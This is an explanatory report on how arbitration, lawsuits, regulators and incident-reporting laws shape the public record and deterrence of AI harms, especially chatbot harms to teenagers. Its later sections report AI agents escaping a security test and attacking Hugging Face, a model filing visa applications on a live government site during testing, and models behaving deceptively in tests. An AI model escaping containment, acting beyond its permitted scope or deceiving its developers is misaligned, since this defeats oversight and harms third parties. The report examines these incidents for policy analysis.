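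A death can also reach the databases without a lawsuit. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) concerns Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, England, and mentions no legal claim. Coroners in England normally hold a public inquest into a death like this, so reporters can hear evidence about a chatbot even if the family never sues.

### *Keller v. UDR* and rent-setting software

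In the third case, news coverage appeared well before the database entry. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022, ProPublica reported that the software used private data from competing landlords and might be pushing rents up. Renters began to sue within days.

The AI Incident Database added *Keller v. UDR* as Incident 1618 in the summer of 2026. UDR, which owns and manages apartments, is accused of using RealPage's algorithms to set rents in San Diego. Journalists had already exposed the nationwide practice, but the suit tied it to one landlord and one city, which gave the editors a specific event to record. Unlike almost every other entry added that summer, this one has no incident date, perhaps because an overcharge spread over years of rent has no obvious first day.

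The most revealing internal evidence about RealPage came from the lawsuit that the US Justice Department and several states filed against the company in August 2024. They quoted its executives and internal documents, which they had obtained in their own investigation, so no renter had to win a discovery dispute first.

Renters usually have no contract with the company whose software recommends their rent, so its terms are unlikely to keep them out of court. A subscriber overcharged by a chatbot provider is more likely to be kept out, even if the loss is similar, because subscribers usually have to accept the provider's terms.

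### How many entries begin with a lawsuit

No one appears to have published the share of AI incidents that first became public through lawsuits. The AI Incident Database publishes statistics on which outlets report incidents and how long after an incident the first report appears, but none on lawsuits.

By a rough count of titles, eight of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May, June and July 2026 name a court case. In seven of them, the harm is an error in the legal papers themselves, such as a citation to a case that an AI system invented. Only *Keller v. UDR* is about a product's effect on consumers.

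One in 148 is a minimum, because entry titles rarely show how a case became public. The titles of Sewell's and Adam's entries don't mention a lawsuit, although each entry stems from one. A reliable figure would require opening every entry and finding its earliest source.

The count does show a bias. Of the 148 entries, 11 concern AI errors in court papers, the same number Atherton lists for chatbots involved in self-harm, violence or similar risks. The two problems are very unlikely to be equally common or equally serious. Errors in court papers are more likely to be recorded because anyone can read a filing, the opposing lawyers have every reason to check its citations, and a judge who discovers an invented case usually says so in a public order, while no one routinely checks the advice chatbots give people at home.

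Government lawsuits also lead to database entries. The AI Incident Database's editors opened Incident 1004 after San Francisco's City Attorney sued 16 websites in August 2024 for using AI to make fake pornography. Arbitration clauses in terms of service do not stop a public authority from suing, so cases like this should keep appearing.

### What the databases miss

Atherton and McGregor expect their collection to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and to miss harms that happen inside private organisations or affect marginalised groups. They warn researchers not to treat the number of incidents as a safety rate without knowing how many people used each product. They add that a lack of entries does not mean that nothing happened.

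The editors' interests also affect which incidents get recorded. At least 13 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and then worked backwards through the local news to find harms that had already happened. MIT cautions for similar reasons that a collection based on voluntary reports will inevitably have some sampling bias.

The policy researchers Wei and Heim have compared designs for a system to report harms from general-purpose AI. The designs differ in, among other things, who submits reports, whether anyone enforces the duty to report and whether people can stay anonymous. The public databases cannot make companies report. They depend on victims, journalists and lawyers, and arbitration mostly affects what the lawyers contribute.

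None of this research measures how many incidents are missing because of arbitration, though some of the pattern in the new entries is consistent with such an effect. Scams and political manipulation account for 52 of the 148, and people deceived by a scammer's cloned voice usually have no agreement with the company that made the tool. Harms to a company's own users, who are bound by its terms, are a much smaller group. But scams and fake videos of politicians are also easy to report as news, which could explain the difference even if arbitration has no effect.

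Arbitration may hide only a small number of cases, since most people with a complaint never file anything. The greater loss is the detail that court filings provide. A newspaper can report a death in 500 words, while Garcia's complaint gave researchers 93 pages on the conversations, the design and the people who built the product.

### What lawsuits exaggerate

Lawsuits could also put too much into the databases, because a complaint is one side's argument, written to win. Garcia alleged, for example, that Google's internal research had "reported for years" that the technology was too dangerous to launch. The newspaper passage she quoted in support makes a milder claim, that executives rejected the program several times and at least once said it did not meet company standards for safety and fairness. She also repeated a Google engineer's claim that the underlying chatbot had become sentient,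 without mentioning that most experts disagreed.

Lawyers also choose which cases the public sees. They usually prefer a client with a severe injury, a complete chat log and a defendant that can pay. A death meets these conditions far more often than a month of anxiety does. In a new field, a few lawyers can have a large influence. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, helped bring the Garcia, A.F. and Raine suits. If its lawyers had concentrated on false medical advice instead, the databases might now give a different impression of how chatbots harm people.

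These objections are reasons not to treat complaints as proof or as a sample of all harms, but they are a weaker argument for moving the same claims into private arbitration. In court, OpenAI could answer the Raines publicly, and readers could compare Garcia's allegation about Google with the article she cited. Outsiders can't scrutinize claims this way in arbitration, whether the claims are exaggerated or accurate. The bias towards severe cases also has some value for safety work, because engineers who want to prevent deaths need to know how even rare ones happened.

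### What a missing case does to an estimate

In this example, which uses invented figures, two chatbots are equally dangerous. Chatbot A's terms send disputes to court, and chatbot B's send them to arbitration. For simplicity, a case reaches the databases only if someone brings a claim.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Serious injuries in a year | 100 | 100 |
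| True rate per million users | 10 | 10 |
| People who bring a claim | 20 | 20 |
| Claims that become public | 20 | 2 |
| Apparent rate per million users | 2 | 0.2 |

Both apparent rates are far too low, because 80 of the 100 injured people never bring a claim. Chatbot A also looks ten times as dangerous as chatbot B. The OECD's monitor created three records for Adam Raine's death. If a database did the same for each of A's lawsuits but created only one record for each of B's cases, A would look 30 times as dangerous.

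Knowing the number of users would not solve the problem. Suppose an analyst learns from a survey that one in five injuries from chatbot A becomes public, and applies the same ratio to chatbot B, which has two public injuries. The analyst would estimate 10 injuries for B. If the real ratio for B is one in 50, the actual number is 100.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If the company behind chatbot A copied B's arbitration clause, chatbot A's entries might drop from 20 to two the following year. A reader of the database could credit a new safety feature with a 90 percent improvement, even though just as many people had been hurt.

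Lawyers' choice of cases skews the database even where every claim is public. If five of chatbot A's 100 injuries are deaths and all five families sue, deaths make up 25% of its 20 database entries but only 5% of its injuries. A researcher relying on the database would overestimate how severe a typical injury is and underestimate the number of injuries.

To correct for arbitration, researchers would need to know how many injury claims each company's contract keeps out of court. California's tables come closest to providing that number, but researchers could not use them to tell a claim by the man with the two medicines from a claim by someone who tripped in the company's lobby.

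## Whether private claims still deter harmful AI products

Arbitration can hide an injury from researchers, but the company that receives the claim knows about it. Whether the company then makes its product safer depends partly on what it expects to pay if it does nothing.

### The economic model

Economists start by assuming that a company takes a precaution, such as more testing or a clearer warning, if the precaution costs less than the liability it would avoid. They estimate that liability by multiplying the number of people harmed by the chance that each one claims and succeeds, and by the payment for a successful claim.

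*Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?* (Fitzpatrick, 2022) describes a model in which the law gives companies the right incentive when their expected liability equals the harm they cause. A rational company will then cause harm only when the benefits outweigh it. If just one victim in ten recovers the full loss, the company bears a tenth of the cost. It would refuse to spend $200,000 to prevent $1 million in harm, because it expects to pay only $100,000.

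In *A View from Within the Fortune 500*, Simard describes how a company loses most of its incentive to avoid harm when suing costs more than the plaintiff can expect to recover, because the company then expects to pay almost nothing.

### A small loss for a million users

Suppose an AI shopping assistant sometimes orders the wrong goods, and a million users lose $20 each. The company could have prevented the $20 million loss by spending $2 million on extra testing. The figures in the table are invented, but the low number of individual claims reflects how rarely people file for arbitration.

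| How users claim | Users covered | Chance of success | Payment per user | Expected liability | Is testing cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | 1,000,000 | 40% | $10 | $4,000,000 | Yes |
| Individual arbitration | 100 | 50% | $20 | $1,000 | No |
| Mass arbitration, separate fees | 20,000 | 70% | $200 | $2,800,000 | Yes |
| Mass arbitration, batched | 20,000 | 70% | $40 | $560,000 | No |

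In the mass arbitration where each of the 20,000 cases carries its own fee, the company pays each user ten times the loss because settling still costs less than the fees. Batching the cases lowers the total fees, which removes most of the pressure to settle for that much.

The result for individual arbitration barely depends on the exact figures. With the same chance of success and the same payment, 200,000 users would have to file before testing cost less than paying the claims. Even if the company fought all 100 claims and paid $5,000 in fees on each, it would spend about $500,000, a quarter of the cost of testing. The class action result depends more on the figures. If the chance of success were 15 percent instead of 40, the company would expect to pay $1.5 million and would skip the tests.

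Banks have used their arbitration clauses much as the model predicts. The CFPB found that companies rarely tried to force an individual lawsuit into arbitration, but credit card issuers with arbitration clauses invoked them in 65 percent of class actions.

People may also be less willing to take a claim to an arbitrator than to a court. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumers are less likely to bring arbitration claims* summarises experiments that found this difference, even when the researchers gave people more information about arbitration. The participants did not think worse of companies that require arbitration, so an arbitration clause probably loses a company few customers.

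### Ten people in hospital

The calculation changes when a few people suffer serious injuries. Suppose ten people follow a chatbot's bad advice about medicines, as the man in the earlier example did, and each suffers $500,000 of harm. A better filter for medical questions would cost $1 million and prevent all ten injuries. If six of the ten sue and three of them win $500,000 each, the company pays $1.5 million, so building the filter would save it money.

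A class-action waiver makes no difference here, since people with physical injuries already have to bring individual cases, as Fitzpatrick notes. If the same six people went to arbitration and did equally well, the company would have the same reason to build the filter.

Arbitration could still weaken the incentive in other ways. If only four of the ten found a lawyer, and two won $300,000 each, the company would pay $600,000 and save money by leaving the chatbot unchanged. A liability cap would have a much larger effect. If an arbitrator limited three successful claimants to $240 each, the most a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriber can recover under OpenAI's cap, the company would pay $720.

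### What publicity adds

The basic model omits customers who cancel after hearing about a harm. If a chatbot has 10 million subscribers paying $240 a year and 1 percent of them cancel, the company loses $24 million in annual revenue, 16 times what it would pay the three successful plaintiffs in court.

Gold (2016), in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence*, argues that class actions deter companies partly by damaging their reputations, particularly when someone files or settles a case or uncovers evidence of wrongdoing. One study he cites attributed 93.5 percent of the fall in share prices after corporate fraud to lost reputation. Fraud is probably an extreme case, because investors who have been lied to doubt everything else the company has told them. Users of a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice may be more forgiving.

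Investors and insurers can ask a company about its private disputes before they commit money, so arbitration hides less from them than from the public. But to price a new risk, an insurer also needs to know what has happened at other companies, which have little reason to volunteer it.

Publicity also helps companies predict which conduct will get them sued. Simard asked the top lawyers at Fortune 500 companies how well they had foreseen their class actions. For some types of case, Fitzpatrick reports, they rated their ability to predict the suit as moderate or high more than 90 percent of the time. For cases based on a completely new legal theory, as many AI claims are, the figure was 25 percent. Simard's hypotheses included that liability is easier to anticipate once earlier lawsuits have produced a good record, and that companies change their conduct after learning about suits against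 competitors. Private arbitration would make both kinds of learning harder.

Lawyers also learn from public cases. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that shared lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the accusations echo claims that Meta had settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A company that loses a public case can therefore expect others like it, a cost the basic model leaves out.

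### Studies of arbitration clauses

There is little direct evidence on how arbitration clauses change what companies do, and the best-known study is about prices. Companies argue that the clauses save them money on lawsuits and that customers share the savings. The CFPB could test this because several large banks, with about half of the credit card market between them, stopped using the clauses in 2009 as part of a class action settlement.

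The CFPB compared changes in the total cost of credit at banks that dropped their arbitration clauses with changes at banks that kept them. If the clauses lowered prices, dropping them should have made borrowing more expensive. JD Supra reports that the CFPB found no statistically significant evidence of an increase.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, reanalysed the data in 2017 and reached a more worrying conclusion. It estimated that dropping the clauses raised the cost of credit by 3.43 percentage points, with a 56 percent probability of an increase of at least three points. Richard Cordray, the CFPB's director, replied in a letter that the OCC had made a basic statistical error. The OCC had treated a p-value, which is the chance of seeing data at least this extreme if there were no effect, as the probability that a particular price increase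 had occurred. Both sides' figures here come from Cordray (2017).

Cordray was right about p-values, but his point does not prove that prices stayed the same. *Bank Regulator Report*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the CFPB's position, quotes the OCC study's author as unable to "rule out an economically significant response". The data seem too noisy to settle the question, and they cannot show whether the banks treated customers better after dropping the clauses.

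Studies of complaints have other weaknesses. The Institute for Legal Reform (2023), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, compared the share of companies with arbitration clauses and the share that had received complaints across financial products. It treated any correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 as weak or absent, even though a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the clauses statistically account for a quarter of the variation in complaints. It also counted a company with one complaint the same as a company with 10,000. And credit cards and mortgages differ in so many ways that even a strong correlation would be little evidence of what the clauses do.

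On the opposite side, *Financial Institutions Use Forced Arbitration Clauses* (Huang, 2026), written for a consumer advocates' group, draws on consumers' own accounts in the CFPB's complaint database. Huang concludes that the accounts suggest financial companies use the clauses to confuse people and keep them from getting justice. Such accounts can show how a clause affects someone with a dispute. But people choose whether to complain, so the database cannot show whether companies with clauses behave worse than those without.

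The evidence about employers is also indirect. Estlund's estimate of missing claims implies that employers with arbitration clauses face much less legal pressure, but she did not measure whether they underpay or mistreat more workers.

### Studies of lawsuits

More research exists on whether the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do. Fitzpatrick reviews several studies, including one of US white bread prices from 1965 to 1976. Three economists used the markup over the cost of ingredients as a sign of possible price fixing. They expected markups to fall when the Justice Department's antitrust division had a larger budget, but found no such effect until 1972. They concluded that companies had started to fear the private class actions that could follow a government case, because class action settlements were almost ten times as large as the government's fines.

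Two other studies come closer to testing the effect of a class-action waiver. In 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court shielded some foreign companies from American class actions for securities fraud. Both studies found that these companies then told their shareholders less. Another study, covering 1997 to 2008, supports the idea that public lawsuits deter companies that are not defendants. It found that after shareholders sued one company for manipulating its earnings, others in the same industry or region became less likely to manipulate theirs.

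Fitzpatrick found only one contrary study, in which companies disclosed more in Canada, where securities law is weaker, than in the United States. He gives it less weight because the two countries differ in many other ways.

Fitzpatrick has been an expert witness in dozens of class actions, and an endowment linked to a trial lawyers' association supported his review. He does report evidence against his view, especially in other areas of law. For example, industries facing more liability spend more on product safety research, but the effect may fade or reverse when liability becomes very large. Studies of medical malpractice have conflicting results on whether weaker liability leads to more deaths.

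Judging by this research, companies probably respond to the threat of lawsuits, including class actions. The research is much weaker evidence of how far an arbitration clause would make an AI company neglect safety, partly because bread prices and shareholder reports are very different from a chatbot's behaviour.

### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI made two major changes for minors after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day she filed, in October 2024, the company introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. It must have started work on them earlier, perhaps because it expected the suit.

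Character.AI announced the larger change a year later, on October 29, 2025. By November 25, it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. It would also introduce a system for checking ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change would affect about 10 percent of the company's 20 million users.

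The company attributed the decision to "recent news reports raising questions" and to questions from regulators. The FTC was examining the effects of seven companies' chatbots on children. Journalists, who needed only an account and not a lawsuit, had recently found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

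But Garcia's suit had helped bring in the regulators. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit. More families had also sued by the time of the ban. The suit therefore probably contributed to the ban, though the company ended teenagers' chats only after a year and much other pressure.

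Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about the age checks. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the company had kept the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on its chatbots.

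The restrictions are also voluntary, and the states warned in October 2026 that a buyer of the company could reverse them. Meta, by contrast, agreed in its August 2026 settlement to sweeping changes for minors on Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes*). A company cannot drop changes it promised in a settlement as freely as changes it made on its own.

### What OpenAI changed

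OpenAI acted much faster after Adam Raine's parents sued on August 26, 2025. Field (2025) reports that its first response to *The New York Times*' story about his death offered condolences but few practical details. After a public backlash, OpenAI published a blog post promising parental controls and saying it was considering letting users name an emergency contact. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the post appeared on the day of the lawsuit.

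A week later, OpenAI promised the controls within a month and described its work on users in distress as "already underway" (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). On September 16, the day Garcia and A.F. testified to the Senate, it announced a system to estimate users' ages and said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict (*Building towards age prediction*, 2025).

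OpenAI released the parental controls 34 days after the suit, on September 29. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its voice mode, memory and image generation. When OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. The teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, but the parent will be told of the removal. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but does not mention the Raines.

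A company fighting a lawsuit has little reason to credit the suit with a safety improvement, so the omission is weak evidence that the suit had no effect. Given the timing, the suit and the news coverage together very likely affected at least when OpenAI announced its plans, though it may well have been developing some of the features already. Nobody outside the company can easily separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the press, because the article that caused the backlash also reported on the complaint.

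At about the same time, Meta announced limits on what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, although the Raines had not sued it, according to *OpenAI, Meta Vow to Fix AI Chatbots for Distressed Teens*. Reuters had reported on internal Meta guidelines that seemed to allow "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta replied that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Meta's new limits suggest that public pressure can change a product without a lawsuit against its maker.

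If the Raines had gone to arbitration, they would have had no public complaint to support their story, and OpenAI could have answered it as one family's account. Neither company's changes show that fewer teenagers have since been harmed, which is the goal of deterrence.

### When the company cannot pay

The model assumes the company can pay successful claims. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and sells a product that could cause $100 million in harm. It can lose at most $20 million, so the other $80 million of potential harm gives it no financial reason to be careful.

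Character Technologies, for example, entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction with a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.ai went bankrupt. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. According to figures cited by Bot Mutiny, it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August. A company losing money that quickly may worry more about surviving the year than about a decision by a jury or arbitrator three years away.

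It is also unclear who will control the product after the sale. The models and users' data were due to be auctioned on December 1. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) urged the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had collected the data legally.

### Are class actions worth keeping?

A class-action waiver does less damage if class actions rarely do any good. Critics point out that class members often receive tiny sums or coupons while their lawyers take the largest share, a complaint National Law Review repeats in discussing the CFPB's study. In the settlements the CFPB examined, at least 34 million people received at least $1.1 billion in cash, or about $32 each.

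Supporters reply that deterrence depends on what the company pays, no matter who receives it. Fitzpatrick has taken this argument to its logical end by proposing that class lawyers keep 100 percent of the money, as Open Legal Blog Archive's *Classic Scholarship* (2012) recounts. Gold's work, however, suggests that how much victims receive affects how badly a lawsuit damages a company's reputation, because the public cares whether they are compensated. A settlement that pays only lawyers might therefore deter less than one of the same size that pays users.

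Critics also doubt that liability influences the people who make decisions. Shareholders pay for a class action, often years after the executives responsible have left. Fitzpatrick replies that companies can delay executives' pay or take it back, and that if executives ignored lawsuits for this reason, they would ignore customer boycotts too. His reply is less convincing for AI start-ups, where a founder can become rich before the first claim. Character.AI's founders had already made their deal with Google when Garcia sued.

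A third objection is that companies cannot avoid class actions because they cannot predict them. Simard's survey is evidence against this for familiar kinds of claim. It supports the objection more for claims based on new legal theories, which matter for AI, but the lack of earlier rulings on those theories is a reason to want more public cases.

Class actions can also directly change how a company treats all its customers, which individual arbitration under OpenAI's terms cannot do. Fitzpatrick examined every class settlement in federal court over two years and found that almost a quarter required the defendant to change its behaviour. For example, settlements barred several banks from continuing to process customers' card payments in whatever order produced the most overdraft fees. Critics call many such promises cosmetic. Fitzpatrick found few cosmetic promises outside merger lawsuits,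 but he acknowledges that he could not assess the merits of every settlement.

The critics' strongest evidence is about compensation, and a class action that pays users $10 for a $20 loss, before lawyers' fees, compensates them poorly. But without a class action, users with small losses would usually bring no private claim at all. Public agencies can make up for only some of those missing claims. Dickinson notes that the FTC has the resources to pursue a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of reports of online fraud.

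## What regulators can learn without private lawsuits

An agency that can bring only a few dozen cases a year has to choose them carefully, and private lawsuits help it do so. A complaint may describe a hazard that no official has heard of, and discovery may produce the company's internal documents about it. Judges also decide what a careful company should do, for instance when a user mentions suicide. A regulator can rely on that standard in its own cases or write it into a rule.

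### How tyre lawsuits led to a reporting law

In the 1990s the tread peeled off Firestone tyres on many Ford Explorers, and some of the cars rolled over. Injured people and bereaved families sued for years before the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, recognised a pattern. In February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, reported on a series of these crashes, drawing partly on the lawsuits. Other drivers then complained to NHTSA, which opened an investigation in May. In August Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres that were still on the road. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths.

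In 2000, Congress passed the TREAD Act. Under its early-warning rules, companies that make vehicles or tyres must tell NHTSA every quarter about claims that a defect killed or injured someone. A written demand for compensation counts as a claim even if nobody sues, so a demand for arbitration should count too. NHTSA publishes the entries on deaths and injuries.

NHTSA could have learned of the pattern much earlier from the lawsuits. *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that a safety consultant and several plaintiffs' lawyers had noticed it in 1996 but had not told the agency, partly because they feared an investigation would weaken their cases if it found no defect. Lawyers work for their clients, so a regulator cannot count on hearing from them even when people can sue in court.

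### Agencies are not bound by users' contracts

Eric Baker had a seizure at work 16 days after he started as a grill operator at a Waffle House restaurant, and the company soon fired him. He had agreed in his job application to arbitrate any dispute. He never began an arbitration, but he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination laws. The EEOC sued Waffle House, asking for a court order against its practices as well as back pay, reinstatement and damages for Baker.

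In *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the EEOC could seek money for Baker as well as an order against the company's practices. The appeals court had allowed only the order, reasoning that the money was mostly a private matter that Baker had agreed to arbitrate. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the EEOC had never agreed to arbitrate anything and that Congress had made it "the master of its own case". Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the agency should not win for Baker what he had promised not to seek in court.

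The majority's reasoning should also protect the FTC and state attorneys general, who have not accepted any chatbot's terms. The man who followed a chatbot's advice on his medicines can therefore complain to his state's attorney general even if he cannot sue. If he has already settled, though, the state may recover less for him. The Supreme Court noted that an employee's settlement can limit what the EEOC obtains.

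He also cannot make the attorney general act. In a footnote, Stevens wrote that the EEOC received 79,896 charges in fiscal year 2000 and filed 291 lawsuits, about one for every 275 charges.

### The FTC's inquiry and subpoenas

On September 11, 2025, 16 days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, as Lennett (2025) reported in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they approve characters, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from users' engagement.

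The FTC asked seven companies much the same questions a plaintiff's lawyer would ask in discovery. It could question them all at once, without first finding an injured user or defeating a motion to compel arbitration. It used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

The public learns less from such a study than the agency does. The companies had 45 days to produce their records, but the FTC typically combines or anonymises the data in its findings to protect business secrets, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI 'Companion' Makers on Kids' Safety*. A parent might learn that some companies barely tested their chatbots on teenagers, but not which ones. These studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

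The FTC has since begun an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

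This investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may reveal little about what chatbots tell teenagers. The FTC must also keep most of what it collects confidential while it investigates. Outsiders will probably see the documents only if the agency sues.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts under their consumer-protection laws.

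Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

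These cases can replace much of the public record that arbitration removes. Iowa's accusation about medical advice covers the kind of harm that the man with the two medicines suffered, although he is not a party to the case.

A consumer-protection suit is mainly about whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly. Iowa may be able to win by proving that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while knowing it was not, without proving why any particular user was injured. An engineer who wants to understand one failure could learn more from a family's lawsuit, because the cause of the injury is usually the central dispute in those cases.

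The attorneys general also decide when to act, and most of them are elected politicians. Seven of the eight are Republicans. In 2023, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta, which took nearly three years to reach the August 2026 settlement that Levy puts at $18 billion.

It is hard to judge how much the states would have discovered by themselves. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI were already public when the states filed, and anyone preparing a case against the company would have read them. The agencies' recent record is therefore weak evidence of what they could have done if every user's claim had gone to arbitration.

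### What developers must report

Incident-reporting laws could fill part of this gap, because they require a company to tell the government about a failure even if nobody complains. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would not normally cover a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model.

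A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, causing a death or injury;
- the model deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

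A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

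The public cannot obtain the individual reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public-records law. The Legislature reasoned that they might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that members of the public can report incidents too,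 and that each report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the office will publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It sets the same 72-hour deadline and uses essentially the same definition as California and New York, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

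The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger for reporting. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These include incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but an ordinary chatbot would rarely be in that category. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

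A breach in the summer of 2026 showed how narrow the American definition is. OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part and that a California emergency official told a state hearing the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that even in the EU, it is unclear whether the Act required a report, because nobody died and the attack disrupted no critical infrastructure.

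The federal government began asking for AI incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. It did not say how it would enforce this requirement or specify a penalty for ignoring it (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

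Federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the guidance also covers near-misses. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous answers in an ordinary conversation would probably not count as either, because it is doing what its operator deployed it to do, even though it is doing it badly.

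### One teenager's case under each law

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to ChatGPT for several months about hurting herself. The chatbot sometimes offers a crisis line and sometimes encourages her to do it. She seriously injures herself, and her parents send OpenAI the conversations.

OpenAI would almost certainly not have to report this under SB 53. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model did not deceive OpenAI to escape its controls. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that it includes a model breaking its own safety rules, but the phrase more naturally describes a system that its developer cannot stop or correct. The catastrophic-risk category does not fit either. Even if 60 teenagers were injured after similar conversations, these would normally count as 60 separate incidents with one victim each, and none would involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or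 an escape.

The answer should be the same in New York and Illinois. In California, her parents could use the state's public reporting channel, but officials only "may" review a report from the public, whereas they must review one from a developer.

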